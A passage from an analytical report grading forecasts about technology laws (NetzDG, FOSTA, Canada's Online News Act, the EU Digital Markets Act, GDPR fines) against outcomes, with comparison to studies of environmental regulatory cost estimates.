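This account of the companies' motives is reasonable, but the evidence fits others too. Quick removals may mean that most of the deleted posts were obvious cases. YouTube's removal rate stayed between 22 and 27 percent while the NetzDG share fell sharply, which suggests that YouTube mostly changed its grounds for deleting posts rather than how many it deleted. Platforms were also under pressure from an EU code of conduct on hate speech they had signed in 2016, and were tightening their rules worldwide. Without a comparison country, nobody can say how much of this would have happened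 anyway.

The platforms' incentives were also less one-sided than the critics had assumed. Networks could be fined only for systematic failures, not for a single wrong decision, and by early 2021 the Federal Office of Justice had not fined any network for failing to delete posts. Deleting lawful posts had started to carry a legal risk too. Echikson and Knodt list four German court rulings from August and September 2018 on Facebook's power to delete posts or block users under its own rules, two against Facebook and two in its favour. A 2021 amendment then gave authors a right to ask the platform to review a deletion.

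### What people predicted about FOSTA

The American law, FOSTA, gave platforms much more to fear. It threatened website operators with prison and allowed state prosecutions and lawsuits by trafficking victims. It had no complaint procedure, no deadline and no list of steps that would protect a platform from liability.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a House subcommittee in November 2017 that weakening Section 230 would bring back the "moderator's dilemma". A platform that checks its users' posts may learn about illegal ones and so become liable for them. It can avoid this by checking less, or by checking so strictly that it also removes lawful posts. As the Senate passed a bill to weaken Section 230 in March 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted that platforms would become much more restrictive and would censor innocent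 people. Sex workers' organisations predicted physical harm, because online advertising let sex workers screen clients and warn each other about dangerous ones. The organisations expected its loss to push people onto the street or back to pimps.

Supporters predicted more prosecutions. Ann Wagner, who introduced the House bill, promised more cases against websites that advertised victims, and more convictions. In a February 2018 letter to the House, the Justice Department supported the bill's aims but warned that one provision would give prosecutors additional elements to prove at trial.

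### Services that closed

The closures began before the president had signed the bill. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, took down its American personals section within two days of the Senate vote. It named the bill in its notice and said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. The section carried ordinary dating advertisements as well as advertisements for paid sex, so closing it removed lawful speech on a large scale. Reddit banned several forums about escorts in the same week, under a new rule against deals for paid sexual services. Pounced.org, a small dating site for fans of animal characters, closed and blamed the law, although it had nothing to do with prostitution.

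These cases are strong evidence because of their timing and because Craigslist and Pounced.org gave the law as their reason. Backpage, then the leading site for sex advertisements, does not belong on the list, though people often add it. The FBI seized it on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, and prosecutors charged its operators under older statutes.

Courts later read FOSTA more narrowly than the platforms had feared. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Reddit that victims can sue a website under the FOSTA exception only if the site itself knowingly took part in trafficking. In 2023 another appeals court upheld the criminal offence but limited it to conduct amounting to aiding and abetting prostitution. By then, Craigslist had still not reopened its personals section.

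### How often prosecutors used the law

In its 2021 review, the GAO found only one use of the new offence, a case against the operator of a site that had tried to replace Backpage. Prosecutors had not sought restitution for victims under the offence. One person had sued for damages under the new section, and the court dismissed the case.

The auditors counted at least 11 criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran platforms in the online sex market, nearly all under older laws on racketeering, money laundering and similar offences. The law's supporters were therefore wrong to think that prosecutors lacked an offence to charge. The auditors also reported that the market scattered after the authorities seized Backpage, with many sites moving abroad, which made it harder for police to gather tips and evidence. That may be mostly an effect of the seizure and not of FOSTA.

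### Evidence of harm to sex workers

The evidence on safety is weaker. In 2020 Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, of the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, published a survey of 98 people who sold sex online and a smaller group who worked on the street. Almost three-quarters of the online group said their income had become less stable since the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey is useful testimony about how those affected experienced the law, but the respondents were not a random sample, many knew of the campaign against the law, and the survey covers the effects of losing Backpage as well as those of FOSTA.

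The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp studied the opening of Craigslist's erotic services section in different American cities between 2002 and 2010. In a working-paper version of the study, they estimated that the openings reduced the number of women killed by 10 to 17 percent. If that is right, closing such sections would lead to more women being killed. The estimate seems too large, however, because it covers all female homicides and sex workers are only a small share of the victims. It also concerns the opening of one service, years before FOSTA, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the law's effect.

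### Why the FOSTA forecast was better supported

| Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NetzDG critics, 2017: platforms will grant most complaints | The three largest networks rejected most complaints in every half-year | Wrong |
| Sitte, June 2017: most networks will err on the side of deletion | Nobody sampled the deleted posts | Untestable |
| Goldman and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2017–2018: FOSTA will make platforms restrict lawful speech | Craigslist closed its personals section, and other services closed or banned forums | Accurate on direction |
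| Sex workers' organisations, 2018: FOSTA will put sex workers at greater risk | One survey supports it, with no comparison group | Untestable |
| Wagner, 2018: FOSTA will bring more prosecutions of websites | One case under the new offence in three years | Wrong |

The prediction of over-removal is much better supported for FOSTA than for NetzDG, and the formula at the start of this section helps explain why. Under FOSTA, F included a prison sentence for the people who ran a site, and C was small because Craigslist could drop its personals and keep the rest of its business. Under NetzDG, F was a fine for systematic failure, which a network could avoid by handling complaints adequately, and C was larger because posts were the networks' core product.

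The laws also required different decisions. A moderator handling a NetzDG complaint could look at the post it identified and leave it up. FOSTA did not identify particular posts, so a platform that wanted to be safe had to judge every advertisement in a category, and closing the category was cheaper. Goldman's dilemma strengthened the incentive to close it, because a site that read the advertisements carefully might create evidence of what it knew.

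The comparison is not entirely fair to the critics of NetzDG, because a closed section is easy to see and comes with a public notice, while a lawful comment that a filter deletes in Germany leaves almost no trace. The published figures could be the same even if the critics' milder prediction was right about thousands of posts.

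## Laws that make platforms pay or open up

Craigslist responded to FOSTA by closing the part of its site that the law made risky. Withdrawal, in which a company stops offering a product or service where a law applies instead of complying, also made the official forecast for Canada's Online News Act inaccurate, because Meta removed news from its platforms rather than pay for it. The forecast contained a number, a method and an assumption about each company, so readers can work out how much of the error came from each. The EU's Digital Markets Act mostly requires companies to give rivals access rather than pay money, and it is still too early to grade many of the predictions about it.

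### The forecast of C$329 million a year

On 6 October 2022, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who estimates the cost of bills for Canada's parliament, forecast that platforms would pay news businesses C$329.2 million a year and that the businesses would spend C$20.8 million negotiating their first deals. Yves Giroux, who held the post, and the analyst Rolande Kpekou Tossou explained the method to senators in June 2023 (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2023). They had estimated what Canadian news organisations spent on producing news, using totals from the tax agency and the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC. They then assumed that Google would cover 20 percent of that cost and Facebook 10 percent.

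The 30 percent figure came from Australia, the only country that had tried a similar law. The Australian deals were secret, but a published report put their total at between 20 and 30 percent of the cost of producing news. Kpekou Tossou also talked to companies that had signed deals. The forecast used the top of the report's range. At 20 percent, it would have been C$219 million.

Senator Paula Simons compared the exercise to "casting a horoscope", and Giroux conceded that the margin of error was probably high.

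Canadian Heritage, the department behind the bill, had a much lower figure. Michael Geist, a law professor and prominent critic of the bill, quotes the official Owen Ripley in a December 2022 blog post, *Big Cost, Smaller Benefit*. Ripley told a parliamentary committee that internal modelling pointed to "more around $150 million", and said this estimate also drew on Australia.

### What Google and Meta paid

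Meta announced in August 2023 that it would permanently end news on its platforms in Canada, according to Canadian Heritage's *Implementing the Online News Act* (2026). Google negotiated, and in October 2024 the CRTC granted it a five-year exemption from the act in return for C$100 million a year, rising with inflation (CRTC, 2024).

| Company | Assumed share of news costs | Forecast, C$ million a year | Paid, C$ million a year | Gap, C$ million a year |
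|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20% | 219 | 100 | 119 |
| Meta | 10% | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Total | 30% | 329 | 100 | 229 |

The forecast was 3.3 times the outcome. Meta's withdrawal accounts for a little under half of the error. The rest is because Google paid about 9 percent of news costs instead of 20 percent, so the forecast for Google alone was more than twice what it paid.

The department's ratio is 1.5. If it assumed the same two-to-one split between the companies, it expected C$100 million from Google, the amount Google agreed to pay, and its error came entirely from its forecast for Meta. Ripley gave no split, so this is only a guess.

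The table divides the error arithmetically and may understate the effect of Meta's exit. Giroux told the senators that if one platform left, the other would have much more power to negotiate lower payments, though he doubted that the difference would be large. Google's agreement also differed from the bargaining that the forecast assumed, and no arbitrator set a price for Canadian news. According to the CRTC's *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025*, Google invited organisations to apply to represent the news industry and reached a single agreement with one of them, the Canadian Journalism Collective.

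The single agreement also makes it impossible to test the forecast of C$20.8 million in negotiating costs, which assumed that businesses would bargain individually. The forecast of how the money would be divided can be checked only loosely. The Parliamentary Budget Officer expected more than 75 percent to go to broadcasters such as Bell, Rogers and the CBC. The collective pays according to how many full-time employees produce news. Its largest recipient in 2026 was the newspaper publisher Postmedia, with C$10.3 million, ahead of Bell Media with C$8.6 million (Legree, 2026, *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act*).

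### Why the Australian code misled

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 lets the government force a platform into arbitration with news publishers, but only after the treasurer designates the platform. When the Canadians made their forecasts, no treasurer had designated one. Google and Meta had avoided designation by signing deals with publishers, reportedly worth more than A$200 million. Those payments showed how much the two companies would pay to keep the law from applying to them.

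Pablo Rodriguez, the Canadian heritage minister, told the senators that the bill followed the Australian model, "which led to fair compensation for news media", and improved on it. Among other changes, the Canadian act covered any platform that exceeded certain size thresholds and had a strong bargaining position over news businesses, without a minister having to designate it. A platform could avoid the duty to bargain by earning an exemption or by no longer carrying news.

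Meta had also shown in Australia that it could do so. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news there for about a week, and restored it after the government agreed to amend the bill. The forecast of 10 percent from Facebook implicitly treated the block as a bluff that had ended in payment. Forecasters could equally have concluded that Meta could block a country's news overnight and would want concessions before restoring it. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. A forecaster in 2022 could not have known this, but did know that the deals had end dates.

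A more basic problem was that the forecast started from what news costs to make, which has little bearing on what a platform will pay. That depends on what the platform would lose without news. One senator said that the platforms had put news at roughly 4 percent of their advertising revenue. Online advertising in Canada came to C$18.4 billion in 2024, by Canadian Heritage's figures, and Google and Facebook received nearly 75 percent of it, or C$13.8 billion. Four percent of their share is about C$550 million, which would make payments of C$329 million look affordable. But the platforms might lose less than that without news, because a person who finds no news on Facebook may stay for the family photographs and see the same number of advertisements. Facebook had told Giroux's office that it got very little value from news, which he said he could not verify.

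### Who expected Meta to leave

Geist wrote in December 2022 that Facebook had said it would consider blocking news because it might have to pay hundreds of millions. He warned that a block would reduce both the money from the law and the reach of Canadian outlets, and put some publishers' existing deals with the platforms at risk. By June 2023 Facebook's owner, Meta, was saying that it intended to leave the Canadian news market. At a hearing, Simons asked Giroux whether he had calculated what would happen if Facebook or Google withdrew. He said he had not, because it would be "a totally different ballgame". He later told the hearing that losing one platform would be a social experiment that Canada probably would not carry out, but Meta began blocking news within two months.

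A company's threat to withdraw is hard for a forecaster to use as evidence, because the company wants to change the law and also controls whether the threat is carried out. Google said in June 2023 that it, too, would remove Canadian news links from its search results, but it kept them after the government accepted C$100 million that November. Meta carried out its threat. A forecaster could not have known which company would follow through, but could have published estimates with and without Meta. The officer's own method gave C$219 million without Meta, so Parliament would have voted on a range whose lower end was more than double the eventual payment, but much closer to it than the original forecast.

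### What news outlets gained and lost

In its first year the collective distributed more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses, an average of about C$209,000. (Legree reports that the auditor counted 445.) To get money out quickly, it paid about the first C$60 million after checking that applicants were eligible but before checking how many journalists they employed. Some applicants had overstated that number. The collective has been recovering the excess, and a board member said that less than 0.1 percent of the first year's payments had proved unrecoverable.

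The C$100 million is a gross figure, and the law's net effect on news outlets is smaller. The officer's C$329 million was also gross because it covered all expected revenue from platforms, including any deals already in place. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on the opinionated Canadian media blog MediaPolicy.ca, notes that Meta was paying news organisations of its own choosing before the act. Finding the net effect means subtracting those payments from the C$100 million, along with the advertising and subscription revenue that outlets lost when Facebook stopped sending them readers.

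Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, quotes the auditor's report of October 2026, in which some recipients said they "made more money before the removal of news" from some platforms. The remark includes no amount, and recipients who rely partly on the fund have a reason to call it inadequate. Their claim is still plausible for a small outlet that depended on Facebook for its audience, and for such an outlet the forecast was wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

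### The Canadian act in 2026

Google's payment for 2026 was C$102.5 million, and its exemption runs until 2029. Google is the only platform under the act, so it also pays the CRTC's supervision costs. A group of local television stations has asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain, arguing that their news still appears on Facebook and Instagram. Meta says the act does not apply to it, and the CRTC had not ruled by late November.

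Meta is trying to end the dispute through Canada's trade talks with the United States, which has listed the Online News Act as a trade irritant. A Meta executive told Politico that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year (Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Two weeks later an anonymous official told Politico that a deal was close. Under the rumoured terms described by MediaPolicy.ca, Meta would let news back on its platforms, receive an exemption and continue to pay nothing under the act, though it would seek licences to use some publishers' articles in its AI products. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, called the talks confidential (Global News, 2026, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*).

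The Canadian government has meanwhile shifted toward public funding. Geist counts about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news in the November 2026 budget and concludes that Ottawa has largely abandoned the idea of making platforms pay. The total is fifteen times Google's yearly payment, although much of it goes to broadcasting and film.

### The Digital Markets Act after two years

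The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the Digital Markets Act in December 2020. According to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the act was meant to stop unfair conduct by gatekeepers, replace diverging national rules, and make digital markets contestable, meaning that rivals could enter them and compete on the quality of their products. These changes were expected to bring more innovation and more choice for consumers. The forecasts are hard to prove wrong because they give a direction but no size or date.

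The Commission published its review on 28 April 2026 and called the act fit for purpose. The review lists new app stores, messaging services that can exchange messages with WhatsApp, and more than 40 companies that use the new rights to move data. The Commission drafted the act and enforces it, so it has a stake in that verdict. Its staff were more cautious, writing in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) that some effects are "not yet fully observable". The next review is due in 2029.

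It is too early to grade the predictions about browser choice. Since March 2024 Apple and Google have had to show people in the EU a screen listing several browsers, and the review says that alternative browsers have reported a surge in use. Those reports come from the browser makers themselves, and a surge can start from almost nothing: a browser that triples its share from 0.5 percent of users still has only 1.5 percent. Grading the predictions would require figures on the share of EU phone owners who changed their main browser and kept the new one, compared with phone owners elsewhere. That comparison is better than any available for the GDPR, because the same phones went on sale outside the EU without the screens, but the comparison group is shrinking because Britain and Japan have since passed platform laws of their own.

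The Commission does report that at some gatekeepers more than 45 percent of users refuse to have their data combined across services, and that in certain cases the figure reaches 90 percent. This fits the low rate of consent to third-party tracking in the telecoms experiment described earlier. In April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's "consent or pay" model broke the act, and since January 2026 Meta has offered a third option with less personalised advertising. The refusals show that the duty changed what gatekeepers may do with data. The duty was meant to help rivals gain customers, but it is unknown whether it has done so.

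Industry and advocacy groups disagree with the review for opposite reasons. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the industry accused the Commission of ignoring harm to consumers and businesses. The consumer federation BEUC welcomed the wider choice of default browsers, but its *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) argues that gatekeepers probably still break the act "far too often". The digital rights network EDRi blames lax enforcement in *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026). Both sides could be right, since a law can impose costs on companies and still do little for their rivals.

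### Features that arrived late

Companies also warned that Europeans would have to do without new products. Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months after its launch in July 2023, citing uncertainty about the rules. In June 2024 Apple said it did not expect to release its AI system Apple Intelligence, a way to control an iPhone from a Mac, or a new form of screen sharing in the EU that year because of the act. The act obliges Apple to let other companies' products work with its operating systems as its own do, and Apple argued that this would put users' privacy and security at risk.

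Apple's forecast was accurate. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU the following spring. The act may not have caused the whole delay, because the EU release came in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, which many Europeans would have waited for anyway. Apple was also predicting its own behaviour, as Meta did in Canada. Apple could have opened the features to rivals instead of holding them back, and the act's supporters would say the delay was Apple's choice.

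In June 2026 Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) described the delay of Apple's new AI version of Siri in the EU as having turned the Digital Markets Act into a consumer issue. A month later Apple lost a court challenge to the act's application to iOS and the App Store, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). Nobody has yet measured what European users lose from such delays, or compared it with what they gain from cheaper or more varied apps.

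### Fines and an interested party's estimate

The Commission has opened seven investigations into suspected breaches of the Digital Markets Act. By April 2026, four were still running, one had closed after Apple changed its practices, and two had ended in fines. Apple was fined €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere (Digital Watch, *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report*), and Meta was fined €200 million. Apple could have been fined up to about €36 billion, and each fine was a little over 1 percent of the company's maximum. British Airways paid 4 percent of its maximum under the GDPR.

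Forecasts built on maximum fines have nevertheless survived. The CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), from a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, estimated that the EU's digital rules cost American companies up to $97.6 billion a year. Three items make up that total:

| Item | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Possible fines and penalties | up to 62.5 |
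| Lost revenue | 32.9 |
| Compliance costs, including about 1 for the Digital Markets Act | 2.2 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total therefore consists of fines that regulators might impose. In 2025 they imposed about €1.2 billion under the GDPR, on companies of every nationality, and €700 million under the Digital Markets Act. Together these come to about a thirtieth of the CCIA's figure for fines. The association's chief economist then dropped the "up to" and said that the rules impose costs of "nearly $100 billion a year". Oliver Wyman's £5 billion estimate was also repeated without its qualifications in 2017.

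The estimate of $1 billion a year for complying with the Digital Markets Act is more believable. It averages $200 million for each of the five big American gatekeepers, which had to redesign app stores, consent screens and operating systems. But the CCIA has a strong incentive to overestimate, and the companies do not publish accounts that would let anyone check the figure. The CCIA also published it more than a year after the duties began, so it is an estimate of present costs and is not graded as a forecast.

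### What it costs a company to leave

| Forecast | Outcome | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Budget Officer, October 2022: C$329.2 million a year for news businesses | C$100 million | 3.3 | Right direction but wrong size |
| Canadian Heritage, 2022: about C$150 million a year | C$100 million | 1.5 | Right direction but wrong size |
| Geist, December 2022: if Facebook blocks news, the law will bring in less | Meta blocked news and paid nothing | None | Accurate |
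| Meta, by June 2023: it will end news in Canada | It did so from August 2023 | None | Accurate |
| Google, June 2023: it will remove news links in Canada | It kept them and paid | None | Wrong |
| European Commission, December 2020: more contestable markets and more choice | New services, but no agreed measure of switching | None | Untestable so far |
| Apple, June 2024: three features will miss the EU that year | They did | None | Accurate |

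Meta removed news posts in Canada, so it owed nothing under the law, and it kept its users and advertising there. Google would have lost more by removing news, because people use a search engine to find things, and one that cannot find news is less useful.

Companies have no such exit from the Digital Markets Act. Its duties apply to the iPhone's operating system, the App Store or Facebook itself, so a company could escape them only by abandoning a market of about 450 million people, and no gatekeeper has done so. Apple loses little by holding back a new feature, however, and the threat of doing so puts some pressure on the Commission. Companies have therefore withheld individual features from the EU, usually for months.

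The Canadian forecasters asked how much publishers had received in Australia. They also needed to work out what each company would have to switch off to pay nothing and what that would cost it, which they could have done in 2022.

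## Why forecasts missed, and the wider record of regulatory forecasts

Assumptions like those behind the Canadian estimates also led to errors in forecasts about the other laws. The table lists the ten forecasts that have a ratio, from highest to lowest, then forecasts of a direction or an event, and then those that nobody can test. It names a sponsor where an outside organisation commissioned or paid for the work.

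| Author, sponsor and date | Prediction | Method | Outcome | Ratio or grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wyman, May 2017 | £5 billion a year in fines on FTSE 100 firms | Maximum fine for every firm with a known breach | £10.4 million a year for all UK organisations | About 480 |
| Consult Hyperion for AllClear ID, June 2017 | €4.7 billion in fines on EU banks over three years | Past breaches times 2% of revenue | About €88 million in eight years, including insurers and consultancies | At least 50 |
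| German government, May 2017 | 25,000 NetzDG complaints a year to a federal office | Assumed 5% of users' complaints | 684 in 2018 | 37 |
| NCC Group, May 2017 | £69 million a year in UK fines | Old fines scaled up to the new maximum | £10.4 million a year | 6.6 |
| Christensen and colleagues for Google, February 2013 | GDPR costs of €3,000 to €7,200 a year per small firm | Cost of each article in the draft, plus lost revenue | About €1,170 | 2.6 to 6.2 |
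| Singer for the Progressive Policy Institute, May 2015 | Broadband investment $4 billion to $10 billion a year lower | Comparison with years around 2005 | $1.8 billion lower | 2.2 to 5.6 |
| Parliamentary Budget Officer, October 2022 | C$329 million a year for Canadian news | 30% of news costs, from Australian deals | C$100 million | 3.3 |
| Canadian Heritage, 2022 | C$150 million a year for Canadian news | Modelling that drew on Australia | C$100 million | 1.5 |
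| German government, May 2017 | 500 NetzDG proceedings a year | Assumed 2% of the 25,000 complaints | 348 pending after nine months | 1.1 |
| European Commission, January 2012 | 1,000 extra breach reports a year in the EU | Assumption | About 10,500 extra in the UK alone | Under 0.1 |
| Campbell and colleagues, 2011 | Consent rules favour large firms | Theoretical model | Concentration rose, often briefly | Accurate on direction |
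| UK Ministry of Justice, November 2012 | The GDPR brings the UK a net cost | Cost of each main duty | A net cost of unknown size | Accurate on direction |
| Gartner, May 2017 | Most firms will not fully comply by the end of 2018 | Analysts' judgement | Most did not claim to in 2019 | Accurate |
| Denham, August 2017 | Maximum fines will not become the norm in the UK | Knowledge of the regulator | Largest fine was 4% of the firm's maximum | Accurate |
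| Goldman and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2017–2018 | FOSTA makes platforms restrict lawful speech | Reasoning from incentives | Craigslist closed its personals | Accurate on direction |
| Hoofnagle and colleagues, 2019 | Six effects of the GDPR | Legal analysis and early evidence | Four happened, two partly | Four accurate, two mixed |
| Geist, December 2022 | A Facebook news block would cut payments | Reading the company's threat | Meta left and paid nothing | Accurate |
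| Meta, June 2023 | It will end news in Canada | Own plans | It did | Accurate |
| Apple, June 2024 | Three features will miss the EU that year | Own plans | They did | Accurate |
| Carr, April 2024 | Courts will strike down the restored net neutrality rules | Legal analysis | They did | Accurate |
| Sohn, December 2018 | Net neutrality rules return within several years | Political judgement | The FCC restored them, but they never applied | Accurate on the vote, wrong on the rules |
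| Campaigners quoted by Carr | Users will pay to reach websites after repeal | Reasoning from incentives | They did not | Wrong |
| NetzDG critics, 2017 | Platforms will grant most complaints | Reasoning from incentives | The largest networks rejected most | Wrong |
| Wagner, 2018 | FOSTA brings more prosecutions of websites | Political promise | One case under the new offence in three years | Wrong |
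| Google, June 2023 | It will remove news links in Canada | Own plans | It kept them and paid | Wrong |
| European Commission, January 2012 | The GDPR saves firms €2.3 billion a year | Hours of work times number of firms | Nobody measured it | Untestable |
| Christensen and colleagues for Google, February 2013 | 3% to 5% fewer firms in the worst-hit industry | Economic model | No study of that industry | Untestable |
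| ECIPE for the US Chamber of Commerce, March 2013 | EU GDP 0.4% to 3.9% lower | Model of world trade | No convincing estimate | Untestable |
| Hassett and Shapiro for AT&T, November 2014 | Investment 12.8% to 20.8% lower over five years | Comparison with wireless spending | The rules lasted three years | Untestable |
| FCC, 2015 and 2017 | Investment does well under the rules, then better without them | Before-and-after comparisons | No agreed counterfactual | Untestable |
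| Sitte, June 2017 | Networks will err on the side of deletion | Reasoning from incentives | Nobody sampled deleted posts | Untestable |
| Sex workers' organisations, 2018 | FOSTA puts sex workers at greater risk | Members' experience | One survey, no comparison group | Untestable |
| European Commission, December 2020 | More choice in digital markets | Impact assessment | No agreed measure | Untestable so far |

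The figures for bank fines here are newer than those used for the earlier ratio of at least 20. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Finance, Insurance and Consulting* (2026) counts 307 fines in those sectors since 2018, worth about €88 million where the amount is known. The largest was €6 million, against a Spanish bank that had not obtained valid consent from its customers. Consult Hyperion had expected fines for data breaches at the biggest banks to average €260 million. The UK outcome may also make the forecasts look too accurate. Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts UK fines since 2018 at £65 million, which would raise Oliver Wyman's ratio to almost 590.

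Eight of the ten numerical forecasts were too high, and the median ratio of forecast to outcome was about 4. The only accurate forecast, the German estimate of proceedings, was right by luck.

### Errors that recur

Several mistakes turn up under more than one law:

- Using the maximum fine as the expected fine. Oliver Wyman applied the full 4 percent of turnover to every company it selected.
- Modelling a draft that changed. The British estimate included £160 million a year for data protection officers, whom the final GDPR required at far fewer firms.
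- Assuming that regulated firms will stay. The Canadian budget officer counted on C$110 million a year from Meta.
- Assuming that the law will last and apply on time. Hassett and Shapiro forecast five years of investment under rules that lasted three.
- Copying one earlier country. Both Canadian estimates drew on Australia, where no treasurer had yet applied the law to a platform.
- Predicting a large total where only a direction was knowable. ECIPE gave the loss of GDP to a tenth of a percentage point, and economists still cannot measure it.

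The first four usually push a forecast up, because they involve assuming that the law will apply to every firm at full strength throughout. The same assumption affected warnings about private claims. Consult Hyperion wrote that compensation could, in the worst case, be multiples of the fines. According to DLA Piper, Ireland's Supreme Court said in 2025 that the scope for significant compensation for distress was "very, very modest", although other rulings that year helped claimants.

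Even a law that has applied for years can change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. DLA Piper expects the proposals to change during negotiations, so anyone now forecasting the number of reports also has to forecast how the law will change.

### Who did better, and whether the funder explains it

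People who predicted what their own organisation would do were usually right, as Denham, Meta and Apple were. Google was wrong, but its prediction was also a bargaining threat. Lawyers and academics did well, though they mostly predicted only the direction of effects. Campaigners and politicians had a mixed record. Officials made five of the ten numerical forecasts. Three of those five were too high, one was accurate and one was far too low.

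The other five numerical forecasts were all too high. They came from companies selling advice or security services, or from economists writing for Google and a think tank. The Register's *Banks could be stung for €5bn under GDPR* (2017) described the AllClear ID forecast as the latest in a series of "sales pitches".

However, who funded a forecast does not explain the size of its error. NCC and Oliver Wyman were both consultancies with services to sell and published in the same month, but their ratios are 6.6 and about 480. NCC started from real fines and Oliver Wyman from breaches. The German government had nothing to sell, yet its forecast of complaints was 37 times too high.

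Method therefore explains the size of the errors better than the funder does, but the funder may influence the choice of method. Both forecasts that multiplied breaches by a legal maximum fine came from the advice industry. The Commission and the British government each chose a way of counting GDPR costs that favoured the law they wanted. Nobody can properly separate the effects of method and funder, because there are only ten numerical forecasts and no disinterested author made a maximum-fine forecast.

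A cleaner test compares forecasts of the same rule's effects by an interested party and an official agency. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, describes some such comparisons from American environmental law. A 1980 study of five rules found that industry overestimated the capital costs of four and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated those of three. In a study of vehicle and fuel rules, the EPA's forecasts of price rises were more accurate than the industry's. Having an interest in the rule therefore seems to add to the error, but officials without that interest also overestimate costs.

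### The record outside technology

Economists have checked official forecasts of environmental and workplace safety rules much more often than forecasts about technology. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), partly funded by the EPA, compares agencies' cost forecasts for 25 rules with later estimates of the actual costs. It counts a forecast as accurate if it was within 25 percent of the outcome, as this report does.

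Forecasts of total costs were too high for 12 of the 25 rules, too low for 2 and accurate for 5, and the economists could not classify the other 6. In the abstract they say that 6 were too low, but that is the number of rules with forecasts of *unit* costs, such as the cost per tonne of pollution, that were too low. The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules, with forecasts of total costs too high for 14 and too low for 3.

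The EPA and the federal workplace safety agency were about as likely to underestimate unit costs as to overestimate them. Their estimates of total costs were too high mainly because the rules removed less pollution, or protected fewer workers, than the agencies had expected. Sometimes the problem was smaller than they thought, and sometimes firms did not comply. For example, spending on a 1976 standard for coke ovens fell far below the forecast largely because many firms did not fully comply. A law can cost little because it achieves little, and that may also explain why small firms spent little on the GDPR.

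Harrington and colleagues suggest other causes:

- Firms found cheaper ways to comply, especially under rules that let them trade pollution permits.
- Agencies softened rules at a late stage without redoing the estimate.
- Some agencies deliberately estimated the highest likely cost, partly to protect themselves in court.
- Firms complained about estimates that were too low, while nobody had much reason to complain about high ones.

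Nearly two decades later, Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, brought together nine new case studies with 34 comparisons.

| | Too high | Too low | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The cost results are less one-sided than the ten overestimates suggest, because five come from a single study of energy standards for household appliances and four from a study of one water loan programme in four states. Counted by study, forecast costs were too high in three and too low in two. The appliance result is also somewhat uncertain, because the study may have missed the cost of mould in front-loading washing machines, for which owners later won compensation.

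The EPA greatly underestimated the cost of one rule, which required renewable fuel. In 2013, the price of the credits that fuel suppliers used to comply exceeded the agency's cost estimate by up to 1,400 percent. The agency had expected advanced biofuels to develop faster than they did and had relied on a single forecast of fuel prices. Morgenstern also blames outdated information about what firms were already doing and a tendency to treat very different firms as alike.

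*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) focuses on why forecasts were wrong. It reviews 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, and two of its three authors work for the agency. Under 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied differently from how the EPA had expected. The agency had also misjudged what would happen without the rule in 8 cases, and new technology in 6.

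For four rules, the EPA's engineering estimates had ignored how firms might change their business. Some paper mills cut their output of bleached paper, so they needed less equipment. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only 6 percent. Craigslist responded in a similar way when it closed its personals section. Anyone who had estimated the cost of checking each advertisement would have missed that response.

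Forecasts for technology law seem to err in the same direction as other regulatory forecasts, more often too high than too low. Of the 19 total cost forecasts that Harrington and colleagues could classify, 63 percent were too high, 26 percent accurate and 11 percent too low. Of the five official technology forecasts, three were too high, one was accurate and one was too low, though five cases are too few to prove much. The errors seem larger in technology law, where official ratios ran from under 0.1 to 37, than in the 18 mostly environmental rules that Simpson compared, where they ran from about 0.2 to 11.

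The comparison is rough, because Simpson used costs and the technology ratios are mostly based on counts and payments. A difference would still make sense, because an environmental agency can usually count the factories and price the filters before it writes a rule, while the German ministry had no data on how many people would complain to a federal office about a post.

### Why frequent overestimates do not prove bias

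Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that these counts do not show that legislators should mark down every cost estimate. A forecast is biased if it is wrong on average, and a forecaster can overestimate most of the time and still be right on average.

Suppose an agency expects each of ten rules to cost €100 million. Nine of them cost €80 million and the tenth costs €280 million.

| | Nine ordinary rules | One expensive rule | All ten |
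|---|---|---|---|
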